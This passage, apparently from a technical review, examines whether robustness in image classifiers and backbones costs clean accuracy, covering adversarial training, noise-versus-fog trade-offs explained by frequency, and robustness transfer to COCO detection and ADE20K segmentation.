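Several methods that protect a backbone's robustness also lower its scores on clean images. Freezing or rewinding the early layers, for example, cost the YOLOv5 detector about two points of clean AP. Researchers often treat such losses as the price of robustness, but that idea mixes three claims:

1. Robust training lowers clean accuracy.
2. Robustness to one corruption lowers robustness to another.
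3. Keeping a backbone's pretrained robustness limits how well it adapts to a new task.

A trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is real only if no other way of training would improve one without lowering the other. A single method that loses clean accuracy doesn't prove this, because better settings might have avoided the loss.

### Adversarial training

The best documented drop in clean accuracy comes from adversarial training. Each training step searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 with different budgets, which limit how much each pixel value can change. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

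| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, half the images unaltered | Accuracy under attack, half the images unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0–1% | | |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

Including unaltered images in training recovered some clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy only when there were very few training images, probably because it acted as extra data. This gain was clearest on handwritten digits and disappeared as the training set grew.

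Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the trade-off can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = y \text{ with probability } p \text{ (otherwise } -y), \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a weak feature alone is hardly better than a coin toss, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can make that average give the wrong label almost every time. Such a shift barely affects the strong feature, but that feature is right only 95 per cent of the time. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ under attack. For 99 per cent clean accuracy,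 the limit here is 19 per cent.

The proof depends on the attacker knowing the label and pushing all the weak features against it, which random noise does not do. If each weak feature receives independent noise as large as its own natural spread, their average still predicts the label correctly about 98 per cent of the time, because most of the noise cancels out.

A corruption that shifts every feature the same way is more harmful. If it lowers all the weak features by 0.06 whatever the label, a classifier that uses their average gets nearly every $+1$ example wrong, and accuracy falls to about 50 per cent. Shifted $+1$ examples then have the same average as clean $-1$ examples, so no rule based on the average alone can get both right. Real fog is usually less harmful because a foggy photograph contains other signs of fog, which a network can learn to use to correct for the shift. The theorem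 therefore gives little reason to expect that robustness to common corruptions, which by definition leave the content recognisable, must reduce clean accuracy.

In ordinary networks, the two kinds of robustness also relate differently to accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. According to a curve fitted to its results, going from 60 to 80 per cent accuracy cuts the size of the change an attacker needs by about two thirds. But more accurate networks tend to handle common corruptions better, as the steady fall in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet-50 showed.

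### How much of the cost comes from tuning

Researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that it can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, while earlier work had reported gains on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that such studies had mostly used published networks, trained with perturbation budgets suited to attacks, without adjusting the budget for corruptions. They tried a range of budgets on a ResNet-18.

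| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 per pixel | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, small budget for the whole image | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Adversarial training with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 gave 73.8 per cent accuracy on corrupted images, slightly less than ordinary training. Much of the apparent conflict between adversarial training and corruption robustness therefore came from using too large a budget.

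The two noise rows show a loss of clean accuracy that was plainly due to tuning. When images have many pixels, Gaussian noise of a given strength moves almost all of them by nearly the same total distance. A network trained only on noisy images specializes in that distance and does worse with less noise, including none. Leaving half of each batch clean fixed this and improved both scores. All four robust networks still lost between 1.5 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy.

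On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy and the gain in robustness both nearly disappeared. The better of the two adversarial methods lowered clean accuracy from 86.6 to 86.3 per cent and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent. The large gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to how adversarial training performs on larger photographs.

Data augmentation can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations. AutoAugment's developers had tuned it only for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 96.3 to 96.9 per cent and average accuracy under corruption from 77.3 to 86.1. On ImageNet, the two scores rose from 76.2 to 77.3 and from 50.9 to 58.8. The ImageNet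 gain under corruption may be an overestimate, since Mintun and colleagues measured only about three points for AutoAugment on the full ImageNet-C.

### A small cost in 2026: Suppress and Diversify

Suppress and Diversify, a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, is more typical, with a modest gain in robustness and a modest drop in clean accuracy. During the first few epochs, it compares how the filters at the start of the network respond to clean and artificially degraded images. It keeps the half whose responses change least, replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped copies of them, and freezes all these filters while the rest of the network trains.

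An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 69.2 per cent on clean ImageNet images and 32.9 per cent on ImageNet-C. Over eight runs with different random seeds, the method averaged 68.4 per cent on clean images and 35.4 per cent on ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.3 points between runs, so the 0.8-point loss is probably real. Accuracy on corrupted images varied more, from 34.2 to 37.6 per cent. At these averages, the method makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary network if more than about a quarter of the images are as degraded as those in ImageNet-C.

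Changing how the method measures stability changes the balance between clean and corrupted accuracy. One similarity measure gave 67.4 per cent clean and 36.8 per cent corrupted accuracy, and another gave 69.6 and 33.2. The second beat the ordinary network on both, but its gain of 0.3 points under corruption is far smaller than the differences between seeds. When Yang and colleagues kept only 5 per cent of the filters instead of half, both accuracies fell, to 59.0 per cent clean and 28.2 per cent corrupted.

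There is no sign that extra capacity removes the loss in clean accuracy. If the loss came from networks being too small to learn both kinds of feature, larger networks should lose less, but in the main comparison they lost more. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers lost 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 points, and the tiny, small and base versions of ConvNeXt lost 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The larger ResNets also gained more robustness, so they may just have moved further along the same trade-off.

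Yang and colleagues list a consistent trade-off between clean and corrupted accuracy as a limitation, but VGG19 was an exception. Its clean accuracy rose from 73.9 to 75.9 per cent and its mCE fell from 81.6 to 79.7. They also tried keeping two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one robust, and using the strength of the first layer's response to choose which should classify each image. The pair reached 75.6 per cent clean accuracy, against 75.7 for the ordinary network and 74.5 for the robust one. This almost removes the loss in clean accuracy but requires storing two networks, and they give no corrupted accuracy for the pair.

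### Noise against fog

The second claim, that robustness to one corruption harms robustness to another, has a well-known explanation based on frequency. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, which carry coarse structure rather than fine detail. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so a larger share of it is in the high frequencies than in a photograph. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies.

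Yin and colleagues proposed that training on noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad structure. It should then cope better with noise and blur, and worse with fog and low contrast. To place each corruption on this scale, they measured the share of its energy that lies in high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Here $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of image $X$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies. Networks were also trained behind fixed filters. One filter removed fine detail from every image, which forced the network to rely on broad structure, as noise training is supposed to do. The other filter removed broad structure. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, with the average taken over twelve corruptions.

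| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Fine detail removed | Broad structure removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Average | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 58.8% |

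Training with noise raised accuracy by almost 25 points on Gaussian noise but lowered it by about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. The filtering results are better evidence that frequency explains this tradeoff, because filters change only the frequencies a network can use. Removing fine detail (high frequencies) lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, while removing broad structure (low frequencies) raised it on both.

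In another test, Yin and colleagues added a wave pattern of a single frequency to each image and recorded the error at every frequency. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made it much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

The account fails in one case, which shows that matching a corruption's frequencies is not enough to prepare a network for it. Yin and colleagues added random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog to a CIFAR-10 network's training images. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, as expected, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, where photographs carry most of their information. Another possible reason is that fog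 also reduces contrast, which added noise does not imitate.

Training can improve robustness to noise without reducing robustness to fog. AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on everything in the table, and of the twelve corruptions it did worse only on zoom blur. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions they could generate except the one being tested. Accuracy on unseen fog rose from 90.0 per cent with ordinary training to 90.6, and accuracy on unseen contrast changes rose from 82.3 to 90.2. The harm seems to come from training on one narrow kind of change.

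Later results partly agree. Kireev and colleagues found that training with noise worsened performance on fog and contrast. Adversarial training with a small budget did too, although it improved the average for each of the four groups of corruptions. Suppress and Diversify lowered a well-trained ResNet-50's corruption error on Gaussian noise from 67.5 to 57.0, but raised it on fog (from 48.8 to 52.5), snow and brightness. Performance on contrast improved very slightly, perhaps because the method picks its filters using images with both altered contrast and added noise. The same method improved ConvNeXt-Base's performance on fog by more than six points, so the trade-off does not occur in every model.

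*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) gives reason to expect such differences. They measured sensitivity from the gradient of a network's output with respect to the image and found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

Whether robust training appears to reduce accuracy can also depend on the measure. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy under corruption than an ordinary one, 81.0 against 77.3 per cent. But its mCE, calculated relative to the ordinary network, was 108, or 8 per cent worse. The ordinary network misclassified about 5 per cent of brightened images, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 13 per cent. In mCE, this counts as a 2.6-fold increase and outweighs large improvements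 on harder corruptions. Most of that increase reflects the drop in clean accuracy, which was nine points.

### Keeping robustness while adapting to a new task

Freezing the backbone during fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy on the new task, but it is sometimes possible to preserve pretrained features without this loss, as mixing CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning showed.

Lowering the learning rate is a gentler way to preserve features. In the supplement to their 2022 paper, Yamada and Otani report fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME augmentation, using three learning rates per task.

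| Learning rate | COCO: relative drop | ADE20K: relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 22.3% | 29.7% |
| Middle | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Lowest | 21.8% | 26.1% |

Lowering the learning rate reduced clean scores on both tasks. Yamada and Otani see partial support for the idea that small updates preserve robustness, but the evidence is weak. Across a fourfold change in learning rate, the drop from clean to corrupted images shrank by half a point on COCO, and on ADE20K it grew at first. Scores on corrupted COCO images also fell, so the lower rates made the detector worse on both clean and corrupted images. All runs also had the same computing budget, so the networks with lower learning rates may not have finished learning. Longer training might recover their clean scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra robustness would remain.

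They also applied PRIME during fine-tuning, starting from the same PRIME backbone. They left out PRIME's geometric changes because these would have moved objects away from their labels.

| | COCO, ordinary fine-tuning | COCO, with PRIME | ADE20K, ordinary fine-tuning | ADE20K, with PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 36.42 | 31.47 | 40.64 | 40.91 |
| Corrupted score | 28.30 | 24.80 | 28.56 | 30.56 |
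| Relative drop | 22.3% | 21.2% | 29.7% | 25.3% |

On COCO, the detector got worse on both clean and corrupted images, so its smaller relative drop is no reason to choose it. On ADE20K, clean and corrupted scores both rose, so there was no trade-off. Yamada and Otani used PRIME's default settings, which were designed for ImageNet classification, and note that tuning might help. The loss of five points of clean AP looks more like a poor fit between those settings and detection than a general consequence of robustness.

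Even the ADE20K result may not be general. In a supplementary experiment that used PRIME in fine-tuning, a plain ResNet-50 backbone had a relative drop of 28.2 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent in the main experiment without PRIME. For the backbone pretrained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the relative drop was 25.4 per cent with PRIME and 21.4 per cent without it. Either PRIME made both networks less robust in relative terms, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

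Their last experiment tests adversarially trained backbones. In 2020, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reported that such networks, though less accurate on ImageNet, often do better than ordinary ones on clean images after transfer to other classification tasks. Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four adversarially trained ResNet-50s with different attack budgets for detection and segmentation, then measured the relative drop in performance under corruption. The first and last rows come from their main experiment.

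| ResNet-50 backbone | ImageNet | COCO detection | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 20.7% | 24.4% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 3 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 9.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% |

By the main measure in Yamada and Otani's paper, adversarial pretraining did help robustness transfer. All four adversarially trained networks had smaller drops than the plain ResNet-50 on both new tasks. Those with larger budgets matched or slightly beat DeepAugment with AugMix, which was far more robust on ImageNet. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help, because the network with the smallest budget is the most robust of the four on ImageNet but the least robust after transfer, but this compares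 the adversarial networks only with one another.

The conclusion may still be right for someone who cares about actual scores on corrupted images, because larger budgets also lowered the clean scores on both tasks. Under corruption, the plain detector keeps 73.5 per cent of its clean AP, and the budget-5 detector keeps 79.2 per cent. The budget-5 detector therefore scores higher on corrupted images only if its clean AP is less than about 7 per cent below the plain detector's. For segmentation, the limit is about 4 per cent.

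Other robust backbones have lost little or no accuracy on clean images after fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues got their most robust transformer by pretraining on super-resolution. The same pretraining task led to a segmentation score of 48.5 on clean ADE20K images after fine-tuning, compared with 45.3 for supervised pretraining. They did not test segmentation on corrupted images.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 backbones, with and without Suppress and Diversify, on both clean and corrupted images. With the method, the detector Mask R-CNN kept its clean AP of 38.1 on COCO and rose from 18.0 to 18.5 on corrupted images. RetinaNet, another detector, rose from 36.3 to 36.6 on clean images and from 17.1 to 17.6 on corrupted ones. Segmentation models usually lost some clean accuracy. On ADE20K, PSPNet lost 1.2 points on clean images and gained 1.4 on corrupted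 ones, so its average score improves only if nearly half the images are corrupted. Mask2Former lost 0.8 and gained 4.0, so its average improves if more than one image in six is corrupted.
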